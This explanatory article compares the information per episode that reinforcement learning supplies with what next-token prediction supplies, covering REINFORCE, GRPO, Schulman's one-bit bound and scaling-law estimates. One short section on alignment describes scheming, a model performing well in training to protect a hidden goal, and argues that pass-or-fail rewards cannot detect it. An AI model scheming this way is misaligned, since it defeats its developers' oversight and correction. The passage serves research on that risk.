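# Bits of feedback per episode: reinforcement learning compared with next-token prediction

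## How do next-token prediction and reinforcement learning change a model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and outputs a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Developers shape its behaviour by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers inside the network, mostly in two ways. Next-token prediction, the main method of pretraining, raises the probability of whatever comes next in existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model produces text, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. Until about 2023, developers got most of their progress from scaling up next-token prediction. Since then, as the Oxford AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) recounts, they have added large amounts of reinforcement learning, which produced reasoning models such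 as OpenAI's o1.

A token is the unit of text that a model works in, usually a word or part of a word; GPT-3 had about 50,000 distinct tokens. A worked solution to a competition maths problem might be 10,000 tokens long, which is ordinary for this kind of work. The Oxford AI Governance Initiative reports that the first release of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens per problem on the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

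In next-token prediction, the model learns to imitate an existing solution. At each of the 10,000 positions, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token in the solution, which gives 10,000 corrections, each at a known place. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the 10,000-token solution itself. A program then compares the final answer with the answer key and returns a 1 or a 0, without checking the steps that led to the answer.

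### Imitation: a correction at every token

At each position the network's last layer computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into a probability distribution, a set of probabilities that add up to 1:

p(token) = exp(score of that token) ÷ sum of exp(score) over the whole vocabulary

Suk and Duan (2026), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, use the same formula in their theory of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (the RLVR of the title, where a program can check the answer), so it serves for both halves of the comparison. The measure of error in next-token prediction is the log-loss:

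loss = −log p(correct token)

The loss is zero if the model gives the correct token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. It is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. In *bits per sample*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, an untrained model gives "blue" a probability of 0.001% after the words "The sky is", so its loss is 16.6 bits.

To reduce the loss, the training program uses the gradient to determine which way to move each weight. The gradient is a list with one number per weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly and all the others stayed the same. Backpropagation computes this list by starting at the output, where the error is simple to write down, and working back through the network layer by layer. At each layer, it uses the chain rule to convert the error in the layer's output into an error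 for the layer's own weights and an error for the layer before. One backward pass produces the whole list, even for a network with a trillion weights. In gradient descent, the program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process with new text.

A model with a vocabulary of four tokens can illustrate one training step. Given the text "2 + 3 × 4 =", it assigns a probability of 0.2 to "14", 0.5 to "20" (the result of adding before multiplying), 0.2 to "24" and 0.1 to "9". The next token in the text is "14", so the loss is −log₂ 0.2, or about 2.3 bits. If the loss is computed with natural logarithms instead, its derivative with respect to a token's score is the token's probability, minus 1 for the correct token. The derivative is therefore −0.8 for "14", +0.5 for "20", +0.2 for "24" and +0.1 for "9".

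Moving each score against its derivative, with a step size of 1, raises the probability of 14 from 0.2 to 0.44 and lowers 20 to 0.30, 24 to 0.16 and 9 to 0.09. All four probabilities change, although the text supplied only one token, and the wrong token with the highest probability, 20, falls the most. A real step would be far smaller and would change the weights that produce the scores, but the pattern is the same.

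### Reinforcement: one score per episode

An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final answer. The reward is a score for the attempt, here 1 or 0, given at the end. Training aims to raise the average reward. Backpropagation can't do this directly because it needs a differentiable path from the weights to the reward, and the step that turns an answer such as "14" into a score of 1 or 0 is not differentiable.

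The way round this, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives in full, is to differentiate the probability of the attempt instead:

- The average reward is a sum over all possible attempts, each contributing its probability times its reward. The weights affect only the probabilities.
- The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. So the gradient of the average reward is itself an average, over attempts that the model samples, of the reward times the gradient of log p(attempt).
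- The probability of an attempt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so log p(attempt) is a sum with one term per token.

A training program can therefore sample some attempts, score them and average. The resulting rule is REINFORCE, the simplest of the policy-gradient methods ("policy" is the field's word for the model that chooses the actions):

change in weights = step size × advantage × sum over tokens of the gradient of log p(token)

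The advantage is the reward minus a baseline, typically the average reward. Subtracting the baseline does not change the expected update, because probabilities sum to 1 and the gradients of log p therefore average to zero. It does reduce how much the update varies from sample to sample.

The four-token model shows the difference from imitation. Its pass rate, the probability that it succeeds in one attempt, is 0.2, and this can serve as the baseline. If the model samples 14, the advantage is 0.8; if it samples anything else, the advantage is −0.2. With the same step size as before, the probabilities move like this:

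| Token | Before | The text supplies 14 | Model samples 14, reward 1 | Model samples 20, reward 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| 24 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

When the model samples 14, the correct token, the update is the same as imitation's but 0.8 times as strong. Four times out of five, though, it samples a wrong token, and the update is much less informative. If it samples 20, that token loses a little probability, which is divided among the other three whether they are right or wrong, and 24 gains exactly as much as 14. With a realistic vocabulary, as *bits per sample* points out, an untrained model would need about 100,000 guesses to sample "blue".

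For a real maths problem nobody knows the pass rate in advance, so the training program has to estimate a baseline. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used policy-gradient method, does it with a second network, about as large as the model itself, that learns to predict the reward from each token onward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO. The model makes several attempts at the same question, and the group's average reward becomes the baseline:

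advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is right, it gets +3.87 and the others get −0.26. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the rewards contribute nothing to the update. Some researchers don't divide by the standard deviation because, as Lambert explains, doing so gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the attempts had the same result. In the experiments for *LoRA Without Regret*, the AI company Thinking Machines subtracted the mean but didn't divide by the standard deviation.

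DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning, using GRPO, directly to a pretrained model. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and an attempt could run to 32,768 tokens, later 65,536. The reward gave equal weight to getting the correct answer and to putting the reasoning and answer inside the required tags. This gave slightly more information than a right-or-wrong grade, but it didn't assess the reasoning itself. After 10,400 steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Feng, in *Training LLMs using RL*, compares the method to teaching a fifth grader by machine-marking only her final answer, then adjusting every neuron in her brain to make what she just wrote more or less likely.

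The REINFORCE rule is very nearly the same as the imitation rule, since both add up the gradient of log p(token) over all the tokens of a text. *DeepSeekMath* writes a family of methods as one formula, with a coefficient in front of each token's gradient that depends on the method. For imitation of chosen texts, the coefficient is always 1. For fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, it is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For GRPO, it is the advantage plus a term that keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself, though Lambert says many recent reasoning set-ups switch that term off. Reinforcement learning of this type is therefore imitation of the model's own text, scaled by one number, and when that number is negative, training makes the text less likely.

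Backpropagation works the same way in next-token prediction and reinforcement learning. An update from a single reward still reaches every weight, and the gradient of log p is exact at each token of a 10,000-token episode. But the advantage that multiplies those gradients is crude. When the reward comes at the end of the episode, GRPO applies the same advantage to the step that solved the problem and to an earlier step that didn't help.

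Averaged over many attempts, though, the detour need not matter. Suk and Duan show that for a 0-or-1 reward and a pass rate p, the expected update on a question is proportional to

p(1 − p) × (average gradient of log p(attempt) over right attempts − the same average over wrong attempts)

Anything that pushes the weights equally in right and wrong attempts cancels out in this difference. With only 16 attempts, it doesn't cancel completely, and what remains is noise.

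### Bits, entropy and mutual information

We can compare the two signals in bits. A bit is the information gained from learning the outcome of a fair coin toss. An outcome of probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so a token's log-loss is also the information gained from seeing that token, given the model's prediction.

Entropy is the average of this quantity over all the outcomes, weighted by how often each occurs. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, heads carries only 0.15 bits and tails 3.32, and the weighted average is 0.47 bits. A pass-or-fail reward is a coin of this sort, with the pass rate p as its bias:

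entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Mutual information measures how much, on average, learning one quantity reduces uncertainty (entropy) about another. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and misreports the result one time in ten. Before the report, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the coin. Afterwards, the coin is 90% likely to be as reported, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The mutual information between the report and the coin is therefore 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Mutual information can never exceed the entropy of either quantity, so a pass-or-fail mark carries at most one bit about anything, however long the attempt.

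Mutual information is always information about something, so a count of bits is open to dispute unless it specifies what the bits are about. A token in the middle of a solution may carry several bits about how the text continues but almost none about how to solve the problem. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) uses this distinction to defend reinforcement learning, arguing that the reward supplies very few bits but that all of them concern success at the task.

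### Why the comparison matters for alignment

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. One of its central worries is scheming, also called deceptive alignment, in which a model performs well in training in order to protect or advance a hidden long-term goal. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses the word only for models that do this to gain power later for themselves or other AIs. He estimated a probability of about 25% that standard training methods would produce such a model, if the model was goal-directed and understood its own training. Whether training would remove a hidden goal depends on what the training signal can distinguish. Some people argue that gradient descent would remove it because it corrects every weight, and Carlsmith thinks it plausible that training would keep changing a model's goals after scheming began. But if a scheming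 model and an honest one write the same attempts, they earn the same rewards and can't be distinguished by counting right and wrong answers. Gradient descent would still change the weights behind the goal, but according to their effect on token probabilities, which may have little to do with the goal.

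## How many bits can one end-of-episode reward carry?

A pass-or-fail reward has an entropy of at most one bit. The resulting update also depends on the text the model wrote, which may be 10,000 tokens long and could in principle carry its own information. In September 2025, John Schulman, who wrote *LoRA Without Regret* with colleagues at Thinking Machines, argued that this text adds no information about the task if the model wrote it without outside help. The whole update then carries no more information about the task than the reward does.

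### Schulman's derivation

The unknown in the argument is the reward function R, the rule that gives each possible attempt its score. For a maths problem, R amounts to the answer key. The history is everything that happened before the episode, including the training that produced the current weights. One episode gives the update

G = S × advantage

where S is the sum over tokens of the gradient of log p(token). Schulman asks how many bits G carries about R for someone who already knows the history.

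1. The model samples its text from its own probabilities, which depend on the weights and the prompt. The answer key plays no part in this. Given the history, then, the text is independent of R, and so is S, because the training program computes S from the text.
2. The data processing inequality is a theorem of information theory: no calculation can add information that its inputs lack. The program computes G from S and the advantage, so G carries no more bits about R than that pair does.
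3. The information in the pair equals the information in S plus whatever the advantage adds once S is known. By step 1, S contributes zero.
4. Mutual information never exceeds entropy, so the advantage adds at most its own entropy.

In symbols, with I for mutual information and H for entropy:

I(G; R | history) ≤ I(S, advantage; R | history) = I(advantage; R | S, history) ≤ H(advantage)

If the advantage can take B different values, its entropy is at most log₂ B, which is one bit for a reward of 0 or 1 with a fixed baseline. This limit doesn't depend on the length of the episode or the size of the model.

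Step 1 holds even for a pretrained model that gets many answers right because of the arithmetic it learned in pretraining. What it learned is already in the weights, and the weights are part of the history. Someone who knows the weights therefore learns nothing more about the answer key by seeing which answer the model sampled.

The four-token model from earlier gives a numerical example of the inequalities. It assigned probabilities of 0.5 to 20, 0.2 each to 14 and 24, and 0.1 to 9. Suppose these are also reasonable estimates, before grading, of how likely each answer is to be right. If the model samples 20, the answer is equally likely to be marked right or wrong, so the mark carries 1 bit about the key. The mark carries 0.72 bits if the model samples 14 or 24, and 0.47 bits if it samples 9. Weighted by how often the model gives each answer, the average is 0.84 bits. The entropy of the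 mark for someone who hasn't seen the answer is slightly higher, at 0.92 bits, and the maximum for any two-valued mark is 1 bit.

The same ceiling holds for unknowns other than R. *STRIDE* (2026) gives it for the information a reward carries about the correct reasoning steps. Attempts with different logical errors all get a reward of 0, so the reward can't show where any of them went wrong.

### Rare successes

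One bit is the maximum, and most marks carry less. The last column of the table gives H(p), the entropy of the mark at a pass rate of p:

| Pass rate | Bits from a success | Bits from a failure | Average bits per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.014 | 0.08 |
| 0.001 | 9.97 | 0.0014 | 0.011 |

At a pass rate of 0.001, a success carries about ten bits, but it takes about 999 failures to get one, and each failure carries almost no information because it was expected. A thousand attempts at this pass rate yield about 11 bits in total, while a hundred attempts at a pass rate of 0.01 yield about 8. So when a task becomes ten times harder, seeing one success takes ten times as many attempts, which together yield only about three more bits. The entropy formula is symmetric, so a model that passes 99% of the time gets the same 0.08 bits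 per attempt as one that passes 1% of the time, and most of that comes from the rare failures. If a model never succeeds, the reward has zero entropy and, as Thinking Machines point out, the model learns nothing.

Low pass rates also make the gradient noisy. According to *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), if failed attempts contribute nothing to the update, the signal-to-noise ratio of a single attempt is at most the square root of the pass rate in any direction in weight space. The ratio here is the average contribution divided by its root-mean-square size. At a pass rate of 0.01, it can't exceed 0.1.

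Grading errors reduce the number of bits further. If a checker gives the wrong mark one time in ten, a mark at a pass rate of 0.5 carries 0.53 bits, the same as the misreported coin toss. At a pass rate of 0.01, it carries 0.025 bits, less than a third of what it would carry without errors. Some of these errors have simple causes. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* mentions attempts that fail because the model left its answer out of the required box.

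If the marks are most informative at a pass rate of 0.5, training should go faster when tasks stay near that level. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this at the Chinese company Baidu in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*. Their models made eight attempts at each task. When only one or two succeeded, the training program made the task easier by replaying the opening of a successful attempt and having the model continue from there. When six or seven succeeded, it made the task harder by replaying the opening of a failed attempt. The program kept adjusting the length of the replayed part to bring the pass rate back towards 0.5, and excluded that part from the update.

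A 14-billion-parameter model trained with replay reached the ordinary method's best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, after 170 training steps instead of 300, and in half the time. In a smaller experiment on maths problems, the training score levelled off after 110 steps with replay and 211 without it. Levelling off took 186 steps with head starts but no handicaps, so making easy problems harder mattered a lot, as the symmetry of the formula would suggest.

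This is decent evidence for aiming at a pass rate of 0.5, but weaker evidence that entropy is the reason. Zhu and colleagues show that this pass rate also maximises the number of right-wrong pairs in a group, the size of the advantages and the chance that a group contains both right and wrong attempts. At a pass rate of 0.01, only 8% of groups of eight attempts contain both, and the rest produce no update. Some of the time saved came from not regenerating the replayed text. The scores average eight evaluations of each model rather than several independent training runs.

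### Groups of attempts

In GRPO, the advantage of one attempt depends on the marks of the others, so it can take more than two values. In a group of 16 attempts, a lone success gets a different advantage from one of four successes. This has caused some confusion about the meaning of B. In Schulman's derivation, B is the number of values the advantage can take, but *Why is LoRA Effective in RL Fine-tuning?* (Lu, 2025) describes it as the batch size when summarising an analysis by Yingru Li. It is simpler to treat the whole group of K attempts as one message. Their pass/fail marks determine all K advantages, so the combined update can't carry more than K bits.

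For many maths problems the limit is much lower. Suppose that a problem has exactly one right answer and that the K attempts end in M distinct answers. Once the program has the texts, only M + 1 patterns of marks are possible: any one of the M answers could be the right one, or none of them could. The group therefore carries at most

log₂(M + 1) bits

For 32 attempts with 32 different answers, this is about 5 bits. Repeated answers reduce it. Suppose 16 attempts at 2 + 3 × 4 produce three distinct answers: four end in 14, nine in 20 and three in 24. The marks then carry at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Treating them as 16 independent coin tosses with a pass rate of 0.25 would give 13 bits. That is too high because the four attempts that end in 14 must all pass or all fail, so three of their four marks are redundant.

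The marks carry the full log₂(M + 1) bits only if all the patterns are equally likely. If the right answer is equally likely to be any of 100,000 tokens, 32 different guesses will almost certainly all be wrong, and their marks carry about 0.006 bits in total.

The low limit assumes that one right answer rules out the others. In programming, many different programs can solve the same task, so learning that one passes its tests may not reveal whether another does. Marks for 32 different programs can form 2³² patterns, so the group can carry up to 32 bits. It reaches that maximum only if each mark is equally likely to be a pass or a fail, even to someone who knows the programs and the other marks. If the marks are independent but the pass rate is p, the total is 32 × H(p) bits.

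This lowers one of the figures in *LoRA Without Regret*. Thinking Machines trained on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, and counted 320,000 bits by allowing one bit per attempt. If each problem has a single right answer, the ceiling is about 50,000 bits. The lower figure strengthens Schulman's point that reinforcement learning supplies so little information that a small set of added weights can hold it.

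### One bit and billions of weights

The post started an argument among machine-learning researchers on Twitter in October 2025. Few people disputed that a binary reward carries at most one bit, and most of the argument was about what that implies. The Oxford AI Governance Initiative published its own case that reinforcement learning is inefficient the same year.

Ahmad Beirami argued that the usual contrast, one bit per episode against one or more bits per token, is misleading. In his simplified setting, if a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, giving it a correct solution provides log₂ 1000, or about 10, bits of information about the task, whether the solution is 100 or 10,000 tokens long. Reinforcement learning is still at a disadvantage because it has to find the solution by sampling, but the disadvantage depends on the pass rate, not the number of tokens. Susan Zhang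 objected to treating one bit as a limit on reinforcement learning in general, because developers can raise it by also rewarding intermediate steps.

Rishabh Agarwal argued that confirming a one-in-a-million solution should change the weights more than confirming a one-in-ten solution. The rarer success does carry more information, 20 bits compared with 3.3. The average over attempts already includes those extra bits, weighted by how often each success occurs, and the rarer one is 100,000 times less frequent. Whether the update reflects the difference depends on the algorithm. With the pass rate as the baseline, the advantage is almost 1 for the rare success and 0.9 for the common one. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, widens the gap.

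An exchange between Dimitris Papailiopoulos and Aryaman Arora raised an objection to the one-bit limit. The reward is a single number, but the gradient has one coordinate for each of the model's weights, and there can be billions of them. A vector of that size can hold more than one bit, so why should the update be limited to one?

The gradient holds far more than one bit, but the rest is about the model's own text. A program with the weights and the text can compute S exactly before anyone grades the attempt. If the baseline is 0.2, the update is 0.8 × S if the attempt passes and −0.2 × S if it fails. The grade determines only which of these two updates is applied, and no other information comes from outside. Someone who saw only the update would learn a lot about which tokens the model sampled, and might be able to reconstruct much of the text, but would learn at most one bit about the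 answer key.

Schulman's limit also applies when a developer fine-tunes a model on its own successful attempts by next-token prediction, even though this method has a loss at every token. The model wrote those tokens itself, so the only outside information is the mark that decided which attempts to keep. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* treats the method as about as rich in information as pretraining. On that count it should easily beat policy gradients, so it is puzzling that it does worse in practice. Once the limit is applied, the bit count gives no reason to expect this kind of fine-tuning to win.

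A small number of bits can still change behaviour a great deal. According to the same blog post, reinforcement learning often produces strong gains in as few as ten steps. With 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each, as in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, ten steps yield 5,120 marks and so at most 5,120 bits, or about 1,300 if every question has a single answer. That is very little compared with the size of the model, but 1,300 bits are enough to choose between 2¹³⁰⁰ alternatives. The number of bits limits how many alternatives training can distinguish, but not how differently they behave. If a pretrained model already solves a kind of problem some of the time, a few bits may be enough to make its successful method the usual one, though they could not teach a model English from scratch.

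### Graded rewards

A finer reward scale raises the maximum only slowly, because the maximum grows with the logarithm of the number of grades. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a score from 1 to 10 carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Some reward models output scores in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, so those scores carry at most 16 bits. The paper puts the maximum for written feedback far higher, at 17,600 bits for 1,024 tokens, but adds that this is the capacity of the channel and that the usable information may be much smaller.

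A ten-point grade likewise carries its maximum of 3.3 bits only if all ten scores are equally common. If 70% of responses get a 9, 20% get an 8 and 10% get a 10, the score carries 1.16 bits, slightly more than the one-bit maximum of a pass-or-fail mark. Ye and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which training has gone so well that many responses get the top score. The score then can't be used to distinguish those responses, even if the judge's written comments made clear which was better. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's extra mark for format raises the maximum to two bits, but once the model gets the format right 99% of the time, that mark carries only 0.08 bits.

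### When the attempt contains outside information

Schulman's first step assumes that the text depends only on the weights, the prompt and chance. This is true of a model that answers a maths question unaided, but not of agents, which are models that run programs, open files or search the web during an attempt. The software agents that Zhu and colleagues trained, for example, had a record of tool outputs in their context. If an agent runs a project's tests and the output shows that two failed, its context contains information about the reward before the episode ends.

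The derivation survives in a modified form. The information in S is no longer zero, so it has to stay in the sum:

I(G; R | history) ≤ I(S; R | history) + H(advantage)

The reward still adds at most its own entropy to what the agent has already observed. But the first term, the information from the observations, may be much larger than one bit.

If a model has to guess a four-digit code, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, and the reward carries about 0.0015 bits. If it instead finds the code in a configuration file and types it in, the episode contains all 13.3 bits of the code, and they can affect the weight update. The file contributes no gradient of its own, because the weights don't affect what is in it, but the gradient of every token the model writes afterwards depends on what it has read. In principle, someone with the old weights and the update could work out the code.

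In practice, very little of the code would end up in the weights. A model that has just read four digits copies them with a probability close to 1, and the gradient of log p is tiny for a token the model was almost certain to write. At a probability of 0.999, the derivative with respect to the token's score is 0.001, compared with 0.8 at a probability of 0.2. If the model had been unsure whether to open the configuration file, the update would strengthen that decision much more. So one bit per episode isn't a strict limit for agents, but it may still be a reasonable guide to what they retain from a policy-gradient update. It would be a worse guide if a successful agent had worked something out from its observations using tokens it had been unlikely to write.

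An observation can also help without changing the weights. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026), a model receives written criticism of its earlier failures as part of its input, and training converges in less than half as many steps. The paper attributes this to the criticism greatly increasing the information the model has about the right action. That is plausible, but the paper assumes it and doesn't measure it. The explanation also concerns only the information available while the criticism is in the input, and the model may retain much less once the criticism is removed.

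Other algorithms could learn much more from the same episode. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) had already treated what information an agent seeks and retains as a design choice. Schulman warns that one bit per episode "may only apply narrowly" to policy-gradient methods. He gives the counterexample of model-based reinforcement learning, in which the agent also learns to predict its observations. An agent that learned to predict a compiler's error messages would get feedback on every token of them, whether or not its program eventually passed.

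## How many bits does a token of text carry, and how large is the gap?

The information gained from seeing an outcome with probability p is −log₂ p bits, usually called its surprisal. A token's surprisal is therefore the model's log-loss on that token, measured in bits. Because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply, their surprisals add.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, wrote the 2025 essay on inefficiency that the Oxford AI Governance Initiative published. He estimated the average surprisal of a token at three levels of knowledge:

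- A model that knows nothing treats every token as equally likely. GPT-3 had about 50,000 tokens to choose from and GPT-4 about 100,000, which gives 15.6 and 16.6 bits. Ord uses 16 as the maximum.
- A model that knows how common each token is, but ignores the context, needs about 11 bits.
- A model late in pretraining, which uses the context well, needs about 3 bits. Ord thinks this figure holds for most of pretraining.

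Ord checked the last figure against the size of GPT-4. He assumed that the model had about 10¹² weights, or 3 × 10¹³ bits of storage, and was trained on about 10¹³ tokens of text. That gives 3 bits of storage per token. The match surprised him, but it is weak support for the figure because networks don't fill their storage so efficiently. Thinking Machines cite experiments in which networks stored about 2 bits per weight. At that rate, GPT-4 could have stored only 0.2 bits per token.

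### Three bits or one

Schulman gives a lower figure than Ord, about 1 bit per token for typical language-model datasets, and adds that it depends on the dataset and the model. Both figures are log-losses, so the difference probably comes from the text being predicted. Ord had pretraining on internet text in mind, while Schulman was writing about fine-tuning and used instructions and worked reasoning in his experiments, which a pretrained model can predict more easily.

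Estimates of the lowest loss any model could reach support this explanation. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) puts this minimum at 1.857 for Wikipedia and 1.367 for Cosmopedia, a collection of model-written textbook material. If those figures are in nats (units based on the natural logarithm), they equal 2.7 and 2.0 bits per token. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) uses 0.317 nats per byte (range 0.260 to 0.334) for web text from August 2026. At roughly four bytes per token, that is 1.8 bits per token (range 1.5 to 1.9). Even a perfect model would therefore have a loss above 1 bit per token on ordinary web pages, so Schulman's figure only suits more predictable text.

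### How much of the surprisal is learnable?

No model can predict every token. Even the best possible predictor would be unsure what comes after "My sister's name is", and the surprisal that remains for that predictor is the irreducible loss. The rest of a model's loss is reducible, meaning a better model could avoid it.

A coin illustrates why the split matters for counting bits. Suppose it lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and a learner has no idea which. The learner gives heads a probability of 0.5, so the first toss has a surprisal of 1 bit. Someone who knew the bias would still have an average surprisal of 0.47 bits. The difference, 0.53 bits, is the mutual information between the toss and the bias.

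For text, too, an ideal learner weighs every possible explanation by the evidence so far, and its reducible loss equals the information the next token carries about the process that generates the text. A real model predicts less well, so its reducible loss is an upper limit on this information. The information is the natural counterpart of Schulman's count, which covers only what a reward reveals about the reward function. Comparing a reward's one bit with a token's full surprisal is unfair to reinforcement learning, because most of the surprisal may be unlearnable.

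To estimate the split, researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fit a formula to their losses. DeepMind did this in 2022 for a model called Chinchilla. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and fitted the formula again:

loss in nats = 1.8172 + 482.01 ÷ N^0.3478 + 2085.43 ÷ D^0.3658

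N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The first term is the irreducible loss, the second falls with model size, and the third falls with the amount of training text. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the terms are 2.62, 0.12 and 0.11 bits. The total of 2.85 bits is close to Ord's 3, but only 0.23 bits, about 8%, is reducible. The formula gives a reducible loss of about 0.1 bits at Ord's round figures for GPT-4, though these lie far outside the range of the models used to fit it.

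The reducible part is much less certain than the total. With DeepMind's original coefficients, Chinchilla's total loss would be 2.77 bits, 3% lower, but the reducible part would be 0.33 bits, 45% higher. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the difference mainly to DeepMind's fitting program stopping too early, which is a good reason to prefer the new numbers. But *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that isolating the reducible loss requires an extremely accurate estimate of the irreducible loss, particularly for the largest models, which have little reducible loss left.

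The estimate of irreducible loss also depends on the formula used. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to models trained on programs. One gave a substantial irreducible loss, and the other, called Farseer, gave almost none. The paper argues that Farseer may be better justified in theory, because a long enough stretch of text occurs only once in a dataset, so only one token ever follows it. That is true of a fixed dataset, but a model could only exploit it by memorising the text, which wouldn't help it predict details in new text, such as the name of a stranger's sister.

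Even the reducible loss overstates how much information ends up in the weights. Thinking Machines point out that the total log-loss over a first pass through a dataset measures how many bits it would take to write the dataset down. Someone who already had the finished model would need fewer bits, and the saving is a rough estimate of how much the model has absorbed. On the new Chinchilla fit, the loss averages 2.91 bits per token over training and ends at 2.85, a saving of about 0.06 bits per token. Over 1.4 trillion tokens, that is 88 billion bits, or 1.25 per weight, which fits within the 2 bits per weight that networks can store. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because it applies a formula for the final losses of separate training runs to the course of a single run.

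### Tokens per reward

For reinforcement learning, the bits per token depend on episode length. In 2025, Ord estimated that long reasoning episodes run to more than 10,000 tokens, which gives less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. He based this on the 12,000 tokens DeepSeek-R1 used per AIME problem, which rose to about 23,000 with the May 2025 release.

For long agentic tasks, Ord started from tests by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR allowed OpenAI's o3 about 16 million tokens per task, input and output combined, and o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. Ord guessed that about a million of those tokens were output. A model trained on such tasks with a pass-or-fail reward would get less than 1 bit per million tokens.

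More recent figures are hard to find because companies rarely publish them. In July 2026, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* described episodes as often hundreds of thousands of tokens long, which falls between Ord's two cases, but gave no data. Episodes need not keep getting longer for tasks of a fixed difficulty. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026), the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast. But developers tend to move on to harder tasks, which take more tokens.

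The table divides each estimate of bits per token by the most that a pass-or-fail reward can supply.

| What the estimate counts | Bits per token | Gap for a 10,000-token episode | Gap for a million-token episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal, all tokens equally likely | 16 | 160,000 | 16 million |
| Surprisal, token frequencies known | 11 | 110,000 | 11 million |
| Surprisal late in pretraining (Ord) | 3 | 30,000 | 3 million |
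| Surprisal on typical datasets (Schulman) | 1 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| Reducible loss (Chinchilla fit) | 0.23 | 2,300 | 230,000 |
| Bits absorbed (Chinchilla fit) | 0.06 | 600 | 60,000 |

Ord summarises the gap as a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. Schulman's factor of about 1,000 assumes episodes of thousands of tokens. Reducible loss is the fairest basis for comparison with a reward, because both measure information about something the model is trying to learn. On that basis, the gap is less than a tenth of what Ord's 3 bits imply, but it is still in the thousands for long reasoning. All the gaps in the table assume a pass rate of 0.5, and at 0.01 they would be 12 times as large.

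Ord's essay for the Oxford AI Governance Initiative includes several caveats:

- The figures are ceilings. A method with a higher ceiling doesn't necessarily teach a model more, because the model may not use all the information it receives.
- A developer can score partial success. A 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones.
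- The value of information depends on its subject. The result of a task is nearly always relevant to that task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is worth very little.
- Training on short tasks that the model already does well is not an easy way out, because the marks are then predictable and carry less than a bit.

Ord concludes that the argument may be much weaker than it first seems, but a factor of a million probably still matters.

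### Bits per sample and samples per FLOP

A count of bits per token combines two separate disadvantages. In November 2025, Dwarkesh Patel, whose website published the example of the blue sky, split them apart:

bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. A sample is one token with its correct answer in pretraining, and one episode with its reward in reinforcement learning. The first factor depends on the episode's length, and the second depends on the pass rate.

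The first factor is slightly worse for reinforcement learning than a count of tokens suggests. Thinking Machines counts twice as many operations in the backward pass as in the forward pass. Pretraining on a token therefore takes three units of computation, while reinforcement learning takes four, because the model first has to generate the token. With 10,000-token episodes, pretraining gets about 13,000 samples for every one that reinforcement learning gets. The difference in time is larger still because, as *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* explains, a model generating text spends much of its time waiting for data to arrive from memory.

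To isolate the second factor, Patel imagined an answer one token long. If the model gives the right answer a probability of p, a label stating that answer supplies −log₂ p bits, while a reward for guessing supplies H(p), the entropy of the reward. At a pass rate of 1 in 100,000, the label gives 16.6 bits and the reward gives 0.00018, a ratio of about 92,000. At a pass rate of 0.5, both give 1 bit. At 0.9, the reward appears to give more, with 0.47 bits to the label's 0.15.

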